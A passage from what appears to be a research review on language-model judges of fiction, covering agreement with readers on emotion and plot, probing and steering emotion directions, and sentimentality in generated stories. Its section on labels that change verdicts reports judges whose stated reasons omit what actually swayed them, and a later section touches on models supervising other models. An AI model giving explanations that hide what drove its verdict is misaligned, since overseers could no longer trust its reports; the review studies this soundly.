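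A study of Persian texts suggests the opposite. In *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had five annotators and seven models rate 200 short literary texts from 1 to 3. Many of the texts were only a sentence long. People wrote half of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rest. The first two columns of figures show the average Spearman correlation between the models and readers. The last column shows how reliable the readers' average scores were, where 1 would mean that another group of readers would give the same averages.

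| Criterion | Human-written texts | Model-written texts | Reader reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Modarres and colleagues conclude that models agree with readers more on "structured" criteria (originality, elaboration and fluency) than on subjective ones such as emotion. But fluency concerns the number of distinct ideas and elaboration concerns concrete detail, and none of the three criteria measures a text's structure. The number of different content words in each text predicted readers' elaboration scores better than the models did, with a correlation of 0.67.

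Attractiveness is the criterion closest to form, because its rubric covers whether word choice, rhythm, imagery and tone fit together. The models agreed with readers even less on attractiveness than on emotion. The texts in *CLIN* are also only one sentence long, so they have hardly any plot to judge. *CLIN* is therefore good evidence that models agree weakly with readers on emotion, but not that they agree better on structure.

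The conflicting results on emotion probably come partly from the texts. The English stories vary widely in quality, with average empathy ratings from 2.07 for unpopular Reddit stories to 3.68 for GPT-4's. A judge that could only tell good writing from bad would do fairly well on most criteria in such a collection, including empathy. The Persian texts are all short and deal with five emotional themes, such as love and despair, so they differ less from one another. The language and the three-point scale may also matter.

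Agreement with readers also depends on which models judge. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 voted on the Persian texts, their verdict correlated with readers' emotion scores at 0.32, compared with 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA-4 and Gemma-3. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better.

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compares judges' scores with readers' scores on the test based on Todorov's theory of plot. The Spearman correlation between Gemini 3 Flash's scores and the median of three annotators' scores was 0.34 for logic, 0.52 for completeness and 0.44 on average across four criteria. A typical annotator's correlation with the median of the other two was 0.40, so the judge's scores were about as close to the readers' scores as those were to one another. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because a median of three people is more stable than a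 median of two. Two smaller models built for judging averaged 0.25 and 0.30. The study has no criterion for emotion.

Prompting a judge to consider the plot may also help. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes a 2024 method in which a model maps the causal links between events before it gives an overall score. This raised the correlation with readers' scores by a relative 3.6 to 16.6%, which would turn a correlation of 0.40 into one of 0.41 to 0.47. If the gain came from the causal map, the judge had been underusing the plot when it scored the story directly.

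### Surprise, creativity and originality

Tutone and colleagues compared readers' scores on eleven criteria with those of a single judge, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the judge one criterion at a time because its scores tended to rise and fall together when it rated all eleven at once. On the 100 human-written stories, tau between the judge's and readers' scores was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the eleven.

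No criterion covers emotion alone, but value includes whether a story is emotionally engaging, and authenticity covers whether its style is heartfelt. Fluency here includes whether ideas follow logically. The tau for each of these three criteria was significantly above zero but no higher than about 0.3. The correlation for effectiveness, which includes whether the story is complete and convincing, was not significant. If surprise counts as plot because it covers twists, then this judge's scores correlated less with readers' scores on plot than on the two criteria that touch on emotion.

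The judge gave human-written stories an average of 4.77 out of 5 for surprise, while readers gave them 3.20. Scores so close to the maximum leave little room to rank stories, but this can't fully explain the lower tau for surprise, because the creativity scores were even higher (4.90) and had a tau of 0.23. Each story also had only about two readers, so the readers' averages were rough.

The overall creativity score seems to have measured different things for the judge and for readers. Readers' creativity scores correlated most closely with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's correlated most closely with elaboration and had no correlation with surprise. The judge could therefore give a detailed story a high creativity score even if it surprised no one.

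Tutone and colleagues' judge gave AI-written stories higher averages than human-written ones on all eleven criteria. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found the opposite when a judge rated plots for setup, logic, development and originality. Human-written plots averaged 2.69 out of 5 and model-written ones 2.02. One possible reason is that a plot synopsis contains little polished prose, so the judge had to consider the events. The judge may also have recognized some of the human plots, which include film synopses from the web.

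This result compares the judge with readers only indirectly. Lu and colleagues labeled all 150 human plots as creative and all 150 model plots as uncreative, based on earlier evidence that the model plots were less varied and worse paced. Annotators who compared random pairs from the study's datasets agreed with the labels 73% of the time. The judge gave consistent results across three runs only 40% of the time. Since it had no criterion for emotion, we can't tell from its success with plots whether it would have matched readers better or worse on how moving they were.

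### When readers disagree with one another

A judge may disagree with readers because emotion sways it, because it misreads the text, because it prefers a certain style, or because readers have no shared opinion to match. *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a study of tension in stories, offers a useful rule for yes-or-no verdicts. If readers agree with one another and the judge disagrees with them, the judge has a weakness. If agreement is low both among readers and between readers and the judge, the task is probably hard. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 423 verdicts where two readers agreed, the judge's kappa with them was 0.36, only about 0.03 below the ceiling set by human agreement.

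The square root of the readers' reliability is a rough upper limit on how well a model's scores can correlate with theirs. In *CLIN*, the limit is about 0.64 for emotion and 0.63 for originality. On human-written texts, however, the models' average correlation was 0.20 for emotion and 0.40 for originality. Disagreement among readers can't explain why the correlation was lower for emotion, because the two limits are almost the same. The models must have been worse at judging emotion than originality in these texts, but they could have overrated strong emotion, missed subtle emotion, or done both.

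Good agreement on one set of stories may not carry over to another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an attempt to improve the judge for the Psychological Depth Scale by giving it scored examples and choosing the best model for each criterion. On the original stories, the correlation between its scores and readers' scores rose to 0.70 for empathy and 0.66 for narrative complexity. The researchers then used the judge on 60 new pairs of stories, each with one story by a model trained to reason (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one by a counterpart without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3).

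Seven students compared the same pairs and hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.19 for empathy, 0.08 for emotion provocation and 0.02 for narrative complexity. The students agreed slightly more on emotion than on narrative complexity, but so little on either that their majority verdict is an unreliable standard for evaluating a judge.

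The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while the students gave it 55.2% of their votes. The gap between these figures overstates the disagreement, because one counts pairs and the other counts individual votes. If four of the seven students had preferred the reasoning model in every pair, it would have won 57% of the votes but 100% of the pairs. The DeepSeek stories are better evidence of a mismatch, because the judge preferred R1 in 19 of 20 pairs while the students gave it only 42.9% of their votes.

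The students found R1's stories more emotionally provoking, by 61.4% of votes, but still tended to prefer V3's. A judge that relied on emotion would choose R1, as this one did. But the judge also favored the reasoning models on the other criteria, so it may have been responding to something else. For instance, stories with shorter sentences tended to score higher, although Moëll's judge gave famous passages lower scores when he broke up their sentences. Sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek result, because R1 and V3 write sentences of similar length. The researchers did not measure how openly the stories expressed emotion, which might have helped settle the question.

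Much of the disagreement among the students came from valuing different things. Some relied mainly on engagement and authenticity, while others weighed most of the criteria. Their comments show the same split, with some putting a clear narrative above emotional immediacy and others doing the reverse. For six of the seven students, at least one criterion matched their overall preferences far more often than random answers would have.

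In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found similar differences in a larger dataset of 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, coherence and changes in emotion, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. Readability and rich vocabulary mattered most to the first group, who were mostly non-experts, while themes, rhetorical variety and how sentiment changed through the story mattered more to the second, who were mostly experts.

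The method identifies which features predict a reader's choices, but not whether the reader wants more or less of them. An expert whose choices depend on sentiment might love emotional swings or find them contrived. A judge's agreement with readers also depends on who the readers are, so the same scores for the same stories could match a panel of critics well on emotion but casual readers poorly.

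## Checking the judge's stated reasons and internal representations

A language model judge can match readers' scores but reach them in a different way, so matching scores don't show whether it processes emotion differently from structure. Three kinds of evidence can help answer that question: the reasons the judge gives, the edits that change its score, and its internal activity while it reads. Stated reasons are easy to collect but often leave out what changed the verdict. Studies of internal activity show that researchers can find and alter models' representations of emotion, but how a judge uses these representations when it grades a story is still largely unknown.

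### Praise that doesn't predict the score

Some models write a reasoning trace, which is the text they produce while working towards an answer. Before editing any famous passages, Moëll had DeepSeek R1 grade 30 texts, from the openings of literary novels to anonymous forum posts, and read the traces to see which qualities it described as good. The traces for the best texts often included praise for "precise vocabulary" and word choice. Yet simplifying the vocabulary of famous passages barely lowered their scores.

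Moëll treats this as a gap between stated and actual preferences. This is plausible, but there are milder explanations. A trace can describe a text's vocabulary correctly even if vocabulary has little effect on the judgment. Plain words can also be precise, so a passage that calls a house "mean" instead of "spiteful" may deserve nearly the same praise. Reading the traces for the simplified passages would be a more telling check. If DeepSeek R1 praised the precise vocabulary there too, the phrase would seem to be generic praise for any text it rates highly.

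The descriptions of good writing in the traces also included "evocative" and "resonant", which at least hint at an emotional effect. But these words can't show that emotion raised the scores, because none of Moëll's edits changed emotion alone.

Sometimes a trace reveals a likely influence. DeepSeek R1 named the author or the work in six of the 30 traces. It recognized George Orwell's essay "Shooting an Elephant" immediately, considered whether "Nobel-level" was excessive, and classed the essay as literature, although Moëll had filed it under journalism. The model recognized four of the five literary novels. Those four averaged 9.5, while the fifth, James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. One unrecognized novel is too little to show that fame raised the scores, but the scores alone would have given no reason to suspect it.

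### Labels that change verdicts and go unmentioned

The test is clearer when researchers introduce the influence themselves. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025 choose the better of two texts and briefly explain the choice. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories from the collection by Fein and colleagues. They added an invented claim about each text to the prompt, for example that the first dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. They then swapped the two claims without changing the texts.

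The claims concerned a text's source or date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. None was emotional. For labels A and B, the tables give the verdict shift in percentage points:

- Shift = share of verdicts for the first text when it has label A and the other has B − the same share when the labels are swapped

For example, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when it was labeled "new" than when it was labeled "old", but the date never appeared in its stated reasons. The next table covers the three labels with large effects on stories. A positive shift means the judge favored educated authors, recent texts, or human authors over language models.

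| Judge, on stories | Education: shift | Education: mentioned | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Source: shift | Source: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5% | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3% | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35 | 6.5% | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5% | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% |
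| Llama-3-70B | 46 | 5.5% | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% |

Marioriyad and colleagues found an average shift of about 23 points on stories and 18 on factual answers. The judges mentioned the label in about 2% of their reasons for stories and 10% for factual answers. Gender had almost no effect on the verdicts.

A low rate of mention can be consistent with accurate explanations, since many verdicts would have been the same whatever the label. But accurate explanations would have to mention the label at least as often as it decided the verdict. If swapping the labels reverses a verdict, the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts on that pair. An average shift of 23 points therefore means that labels decided at least 11 or 12 verdicts in every 100, several times the rate at which the judges mentioned them.

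A judge could also mention a label and still be influenced by it. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, yet its choices shifted by 32 points. By contrast, Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual answers and Gemma-3-27B in 25%, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved their choices by only 3 points and 0 points. The judges may have mentioned ethnicity in some cases only to set it aside. The small shifts could also hide changes in opposite directions, which cancel out in the formula. Even so, a judge's stated reasons don't show how much each label affects its choices.

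The answer format made accurate reasons less likely, because the prompt asked the judge to choose first and explain afterwards. A reasoning trace written before the score is more likely to record what led to it, but it can still leave things out. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed hidden hints in a prompt without acknowledging them in their reasoning.

Judges may rely on shortcuts more when they grade fiction. Another possible explanation is that the pairs of stories were closer in quality than the pairs of answers, since a small influence is more likely to reverse a close decision.

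Emotion would be harder to test this way, because almost any discussion of a story will mention its emotion, whereas a mention of the author's education shows that the judge picked up the label. Suppose a judge calls Nora's story "moving" with and without the word "heartbroken", but ranks it first only with the word. Counting mentions of emotion would miss the word's effect. A researcher would have to check whether the explanation gives emotion more weight in the cases where the edit changed the verdict. A judge can report such an influence, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the angry answer in CALM's dictionary example, but how often judges do so with fiction is unknown.

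### How a probe and a steering test work

If a judge's stated reasons are unreliable, researchers can examine the model's internals. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that research on biased scoring mostly changes a judge's input and measures its output. They instead offer an account of the bias based on the judge's internal mechanisms.

As a model reads, each of its layers represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe tests whether those numbers carry some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is sad. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method, here with invented values:

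- Collect activations for sentences that people have labeled sad or happy. Say the sad ones average (1, 4) and the happy ones (5, 2).
- Subtract the happy average from the sad one. The result, v = (−4, 2), is the direction from happy to sad.
- Take a new sentence with the activation h = (2, 3), multiply its numbers by those of v, and add: 2 × (−4) + 3 × 2 = −2.
- Compare this with the score halfway between the two averages. The midpoint is (3, 3), which scores −6. Since −2 is higher, the probe classifies the sentence as sad.

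Researchers often fit the direction to the labeled examples instead of subtracting averages, and they check the probe on sentences that it hasn't seen.

A steering test uses the same direction to change the activation:

- h′ = h + βv

β sets the strength of the push. With β = 0.5, the activation (2, 3) becomes (0, 4), which scores 8 on the probe, twice the score of the average sad sentence. The text is the same, but the later layers receive an activation closer to that of a very sad sentence. If the model's output changes in the expected way, the direction affects what the model does.

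An accurate probe alone can't establish that. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that high accuracy means the activations contain information about emotion, but whether pushing them along the probe's direction produces more emotional text has to be tested separately. The probe might be picking up a by-product that later layers ignore.

A steered judge could read exactly the same answer twice, once with steering and once without, whereas rewriting an answer may change more than its tone. But steering can also have side effects, such as making the model less coherent, so a careful test would compare it with steering of equal size in an unrelated direction.

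### What researchers have done with emotion directions

By 2023, researchers had shown that language models represent sentiment roughly linearly, with positive and negative text at opposite ends of a direction. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) looks at individual emotions and reports that their directions are consistent across a model's layers and across datasets and languages. The representations were somewhat more distorted for material that models have probably seen less of, such as Hindi or nineteenth-century German drama, but steering still worked, with an average shift of roughly 50% in Hindi and more than 80% for the German plays. The result for drama is encouraging for applying these methods to literature, because most emotion datasets consist of much simpler text.

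The main difficulty is measuring whether the steering worked. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), researchers steered three models towards eight emotions, including anger and trust, using 80 scenarios for each. GPT-4o then scored the emotion in the output from 0 to 100, and stronger steering consistently produced higher scores. But GPT-4o is itself an LLM judge, and if it gives too much weight to openly emotional words, its scores will overstate how emotional the steered text seems to people. The researchers sensibly had people evaluate a sample too.

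*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that relies more on human readers. Participants read responses to 19 prompts at several steering strengths and rated each response for six emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. They also rated how comprehensible each text was. This matters because strong steering could make a text more emotional but less readable, which would look like a success from the emotion ratings alone.

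Activation figures are a poor substitute for such ratings because their size is weak evidence of how the text would strike a reader. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), researchers steered nine small models and measured how much the activation for the intended emotion rose. It rose in all nine, but by very different amounts. With similar steering strengths, the rise for happiness was 16 in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and 7,591 in that of Gemma-3-1B. The researchers attribute much of the variation to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to crowd into a few directions, which differs between models. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Gemma represents happiness hundreds of times more strongly.

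Writing an emotional text is also a different task from judging one. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gets closer to judgment by using tests that psychologists use on people. In one, researchers steer Llama-3.1-8B towards an emotion while it completes an ambiguous situation, to see whether its interpretation shifts to match. A judge of fiction steered towards fear might likewise read Nora's errand as the start of something sinister and grade the story on that misreading. As with the generated texts, GPT-4o labeled the emotion in these completions, so the measurement again depends partly on another model's reading.

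Tak and colleagues used steering to study a model's judgments and choices. Unlike their emotional prompts, steering gave the model no instruction to follow. They derived emotion directions from GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labeled by emotion, and added them to the activations in two of Qwen3-4B's layers. They tuned the steering strength to balance text quality against the effect on emotion, and tested how changing the strength affected the rationality of the model's decisions.

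They added the direction at every token. In the same experiment with a judge, this would affect the model both while it read the story and while it wrote the grade. A higher grade could mean that the model read the story as sadder, or that the direction changed how it graded. Adding the direction only to the story's tokens would help separate these explanations. No study found so far has done this with a judge of fiction, so there is no estimate of how many points a grade would shift if an internal emotion representation were changed.

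### Two directions could still feed one judgment

Comparing emotion with structure would require a comparable probe for structure. Probes can detect some grammatical features, but no study found so far has located both emotion and causal plot, or both emotion and poetic form, inside the same judge.

Plot is probably the hardest of these to probe, because a cause links events that may be pages apart, while a single sentence can be sad by itself. Whether Nora has a reason to buy the card depends on a list mentioned earlier, and the activation for "card" will reflect that link only if the model has made it. To train a probe, researchers would need many stories with and without a broken causal link, somewhat like the pairs that Ahuja and colleagues made by planting plot holes. They would also have to check that the probe wasn't just detecting the awkward transitions that editing leaves.

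If someone found one direction for emotion and another for plot, that would show only that the model represents the two separately. The judge could still blend grief and causation into a single impression of how good the story is, and base its coherence score on that impression.

The opposite result would be ambiguous too. If the sad examples used to train a probe were also better written, the probe's direction would mix sadness with quality, even if the model distinguished the two.

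Evidence about the model's reasoning would have to come from interventions. If the model judged emotion and plot separately, pushing its activations along the emotion direction would change its empathy score but not its coherence score, and weakening its representation of the cause would change its coherence score but not its empathy score. If the first intervention also raised the coherence score, emotion would be affecting the model's judgment of plot, even if the two directions were far apart.

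The rerun of CALM by Lukassen and colleagues gives some reason to expect such mixing, because an emotional tone lowered judgments of accuracy as well as helpfulness. But the models in that rerun had to pick a winner on accuracy, while a judge that scored each story separately on coherence could keep that score the same when the tone changed.

### Judges with different characters

Developers also change a model's internals more broadly when they train it to have a certain character, meaning a stable set of dispositions and values. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared how models trained to have different characters evaluated the same stories, and found that the judge's character affected the scores.

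Garg's main concern was oversight, where developers use one model to supervise another. There is evidence that models can predict their own behavior better than other models can, so a closely related model might make the best supervisor. But a supervisor built on the same base model could share the other model's blind spots. In Garg's experiment, judges only slightly favored stories from their own character or model family, and being from the same family as the writer didn't help them recognize the writer's character. These results are fairly reassuring about favoritism, but less so about relying on a single judge, since the choice of judge can change a story's score.

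The kind of shift matters for the question of emotion. A stern judge that takes a point off every story would leave the ranking unchanged, while a tender-hearted one that adds a point only to stories of grief would reorder it. Both would be effects of character on scores, but only the second changes how much emotion affects them. One could tell the two apart by giving both judges the four versions of Nora's story and comparing the size of the emotion effect.

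Judges can differ consistently even when nobody has tried to give them different characters. Nasser (2026), in *Evaluative Fingerprints*, found that LLM judges are consistent but don't agree with one another. Repeating a test with the same judge therefore confirms that judge's preferences but doesn't show whether other judges share them. This is a problem for much of the evidence on fiction, because several of the experiments used only one or two judges.

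A judge's own beliefs can also affect its ratings of quality. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were. All 15 gave higher ratings to claims that matched beliefs they had acquired in training. A bare assertion of such a belief could get 6 or 7 out of 7, while a well-crafted argument for the other side got 1 or 2, even when the models were told to judge only the rhetoric. Inflated ratings accounted for 88% of the failures. The researchers also ran a fine-tuning experiment with a fictional character and concluded that the link between beliefs and ratings is causal.

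The same confusion could affect tests of emotion in stories. Suppose a judge scores a story higher when Nora's grief turns into forgiveness than when she feels nothing. The higher score may reflect the emotion or a moral preference for forgiveness. A third version, in which equally strong grief turns into a wish for revenge, would help to separate the two explanations. If it scored as low as the version without feeling, the moral preference would be the more likely explanation.

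## Emotion in generated writing and the effect of grading on it

If a judge prefers emotional stories and developers train a model on its verdicts, the model may learn to write more emotionally. To establish this, researchers would have to measure the emotion in models' writing and show that grading changed it, but they have done much more work on the first step.

### Scoring the emotion in a text

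The simplest way to measure emotion in a text is to give the whole text one sentiment label. Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies and vote for the better one, uses a language model to label the tone of replies from "very negative" to "very positive". Such labels are easy to produce, but a single label can't show how the emotion changes through a story.

For *All Stories Are One Story* (2025), a study of generated game levels, researchers divided each story into seven parts and ran a classifier that recognizes 27 emotions on each part. They counted positive emotions as +1, neutral ones as 0 and negative ones as −1, and weighted each by its probability p:

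- Valence of a part: V = Σ pᵢvᵢ

If the classifier gives joy a probability of 0.6 and sadness 0.3, the part scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The seven scores in order form the story's emotional arc. Strong joy and strong sadness in the same part cancel out, so a bittersweet scene can get the same score as one with no emotion.

Xia, Carrasco Velo and colleagues (2026), in *SENSE*, scored single sentences. Their system generates visual novels, which are illustrated stories in which the player's choices affect the plot. A separate model gave each sentence a valence and an arousal between 0 and 1, taking into account up to four sentences on either side. Two formulas then summarize a story of n sentences, where E is either valence or arousal:

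- Affective salience = (1/n) Σ |Eᵢ − 0.5|
- High-salience proportion = share of sentences with E below 0.35 or above 0.65

Suppose the three sentences about Nora have valences of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.40. Their distances from 0.5 are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, so the affective salience is 0.15, and one sentence in three counts as highly salient.

The formulas give grief and joy equal weight, which makes sense for valence. This is a problem for arousal, because a very calm sentence at 0.1 counts as much as a frantic one at 0.9. A story with high arousal salience may be either intense or calm.

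None of these measures records whom or what the emotion is about. For *VIBE*, Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) had six models write about 2,613 subjects, including people, countries and events. LLM judges then scored the affect towards each subject for valence, arousal and dominance (how powerful or vulnerable the subject appears), and gave a single score for favorability. The Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar, scored 0.93 out of 1 for favorability but 0 for both valence and dominance, presumably because the models wrote about them sympathetically but described them as suffering and powerless. Theodore Roosevelt scored close to 1 on all three, so the favorability score alone would make the two portrayals look alike.

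Scores for a whole text also differed from scores for its subject. The same could easily happen with fiction, where a story full of grief may be tender towards the person who died.

The valence scores in *VIBE* are reliable. The main judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.944 and with a second judge's at 0.954. For arousal, the correlations were only 0.773 and 0.418. One of the main results also depends heavily on the judge. The main judge found non-neutral arousal or dominance in 41% of texts with nearly neutral valence, but the share fell below 1% when both judges had to agree. A study that measures arousal with one LLM judge may therefore be measuring that judge's scoring bias. This is a bigger problem if a similar model also grades the stories, since shared errors could create a false link between emotion and grades or hide a real one.

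Chetvergov and colleagues found that the situation described in a prompt accounted for about 14% of the variation in their scores, while the choice of model accounted for 1%. Comparisons of how emotionally two models write are therefore hard to trust unless both models had the same prompts.

### The tone of replies and shared stories

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, put 52 questions to GPT-4 in neutral, positive and negative wordings. Answers to the negative wordings were 11.5% negative, 53.8% neutral and 34.6% positive, while only 15.4% of answers to the neutral wordings were positive. Bardol calls this an "emotional rebound", in which the model compensates for a user's negativity, and suggests that training on human preferences may have taught it to be comforting.

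The study had GPT-4 label its own answers as taking an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question, which doesn't really measure emotion. A cheerful explanation that coffee doesn't help concentration would count as negative. The negative wordings add ambiguity because they ask the model to agree with a doubt, as in "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" An affirmative answer could mean that coffee helps or that the doubt is justified.

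The numbers are also inconsistent. The breakdown by wording implies 13 negative answers, but the overall count is 21. Bardol reports that wording made almost no difference on sensitive topics, yet the table for those topics shows negative answers to 67% of negative wordings and to none of the positive ones. The rebound may be real, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) measures valence more directly, in stories that people and a language model wrote by taking turns. Researchers scored each turn by how far it pointed along a sentiment direction in another model's representations. The language model's turns averaged 0.004 and the people's −0.089, so the model wrote a little more positively, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

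The emotional tone of the model's writing also followed the person's more closely than the person's followed the model's. A one-point rise in the valence of a person's turn was associated with a rise of 0.23 in the model's next turn, compared with about 0.09 in the other direction. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in new material. The gap in novelty between partners was 0.83 for a person and a model, 0.36 for two people and 0.21 for two models. Much of the emotion in a co-written story may therefore come from the human writer, with the model elaborating on it in a slightly more positive tone.

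Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, studied how models rate feelings, not prose. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each amount had its own prompt, eight of nine models that had been through post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) weighted gains more heavily overall than equal losses. People doing the same task give the two about equal weight. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom.

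The ratings also depended surprisingly little on the amount. Marks and Vollberg fitted curves of this form:

- Strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ

For the two models studied most closely, ρ was between about 0.16 and 0.20 when they rated each amount in a separate prompt. At those values, winning £12 is rated only about twice as good as winning 20p, although it is 60 times as much. When the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, making the ratings almost proportional to the money.

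If emotion in stories works the same way, a judge that sees one story at a time might rate mild and severe grief as almost equally intense, and distinguish them properly only when it sees both stories side by side. This is a conjecture, because money is much easier to compare than grief. The models' ratings also did not reliably explain their choices between gambles better than the money itself did, so a judge's rating of how intense a story feels might be a poor guide to its verdict.

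### Stories with a planned emotional arc

Xia and colleagues tried to make generated stories more emotional by having their system follow a planned emotional arc. They used GPT-5-mini to generate 18 visual novels with each of three systems. The full system plans different arcs for different branches, a simpler version uses one arc per novel, and an earlier system has no planned arc. Three small LLM judges then scored the routes a player could take through each novel.

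| System | Valence salience | Sentences far from neutral valence | Arousal salience | Empathy, out of 5 | Coherence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planned arc | 0.084 | 15.3% | 0.246 | 4.43 | 4.67 |
| One arc | 0.096 | 21.0% | 0.241 | 4.48 | 4.72 |
| Several arcs | 0.103 | 23.6% | 0.244 | 4.58 | 4.75 |

Planning the arc made sentences more clearly pleasant or unpleasant but had no clear effect on arousal, although the arousal formula would not detect a shift from calm to intense. The judges' empathy scores rose by 0.15, while the differences in coherence were not significant. This is weak evidence against the worry that emotion inflates judgments of plot, because the coherence scores were already close to the maximum and the systems differ in much more than emotion.

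The complexity scores are more worrying because the judges may have mistaken logical errors for complexity. The system without a planned arc scored 4.74, against 4.53 for the full system, and Xia and colleagues attribute its higher score to logical errors in its stories rather than real depth.

There is little evidence from players. Eighteen people tried one romance from the full system and one from the system without arcs. They rated their enjoyment of the full system's version 0.56 points higher on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 1.39, so there may be no real difference. In *All Stories Are One Story*, players' average enjoyment was 5.26 with a planned arc and 4.27 without one. People may well like planned arcs, but neither result shows that the arcs raise players' ratings as much as they raise a judge's.

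### Do models write kitsch?

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that training pushes models towards easy emotion. They take three signs of kitsch from the philosopher Tomas Kulka: stock emotions that almost everyone shares, a competent but conventional form, and little artistic value. A fridge magnet of the Eiffel Tower, for example, moves its owner because of a happy trip to Paris, not because of anything in the magnet.

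Klinge and colleagues base their argument on the stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which favors common phrasing and probably common feelings too, since love and nostalgia turn up more often than any one complicated emotion. Developers then train a reward model to predict which replies people will like, and train the writing model to produce replies that score highly. Klinge and colleagues see this as optimizing for mass appeal. They add that a model has no artistic intention, so anything it writes can only imitate art.

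To see whether readers notice, they took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story from that premise alone. In one original, Tom drinks on a park bench whenever the joggers are out of sight, and the reader gradually learns about a lost child called Bella. In GPT-4o's version, Sam holds a whiskey bottle and his dead daughter's stuffed lion, and finally resolves to change.

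In a pilot study with 60 readers, 50.7% of votes for the kitschier of two stories went to the model's story. But the readers meant quite different things by "kitsch". For the main study, 101 new readers first chose one of four definitions and then compared five pairs of stories each. The last two columns of the table are estimates of how likely readers were to enjoy the model's story more, depending on which story they had called kitschier.

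| Meaning of "kitsch" | Readers | Votes calling the model's story kitschier | Enjoyed it more, having called it kitschier | Enjoyed it more, having called the human story kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

Overall, readers chose the model's story as the kitschier one in 59.5% of votes. That figure depends on how many readers chose each definition of kitsch, so the separate rows are more useful. The 85.1% is close to a direct measure of how often readers found the model's story more sentimental. Readers who took kitsch to mean bad art mostly chose the human story.

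Readers also enjoyed the model's story more in 67% of comparisons, and a majority did so under every definition of kitsch. Those who defined kitsch by emotion were, if anything, more likely to enjoy the model's story when they found it kitschier. *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a similar preference among 1,682 participants, who rated AI stories as better and more engaging, especially when they thought a person had written them.

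Many ordinary readers thus prefer sentimental stories too, but that preference would still be a fault in a model that judges in place of a literary jury.

The premises may have exaggerated the difference in sentiment. The premise for Tom's story already names a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair", while the original opening shows his state through his actions. GPT-4o therefore started from a named emotion and had to invent the scene. A person given the same premise might also have written something more sentimental than the original, but Klinge and colleagues did not make that comparison.

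The experiment can't identify the cause either, since it compares one finished model with human writers. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would be a better test. In the ratings of money that Marks and Vollberg collected, a model without any post-training also rated gains more intensely than losses. This is weak evidence that some of the pull towards pleasant feeling may come from the pretraining text.

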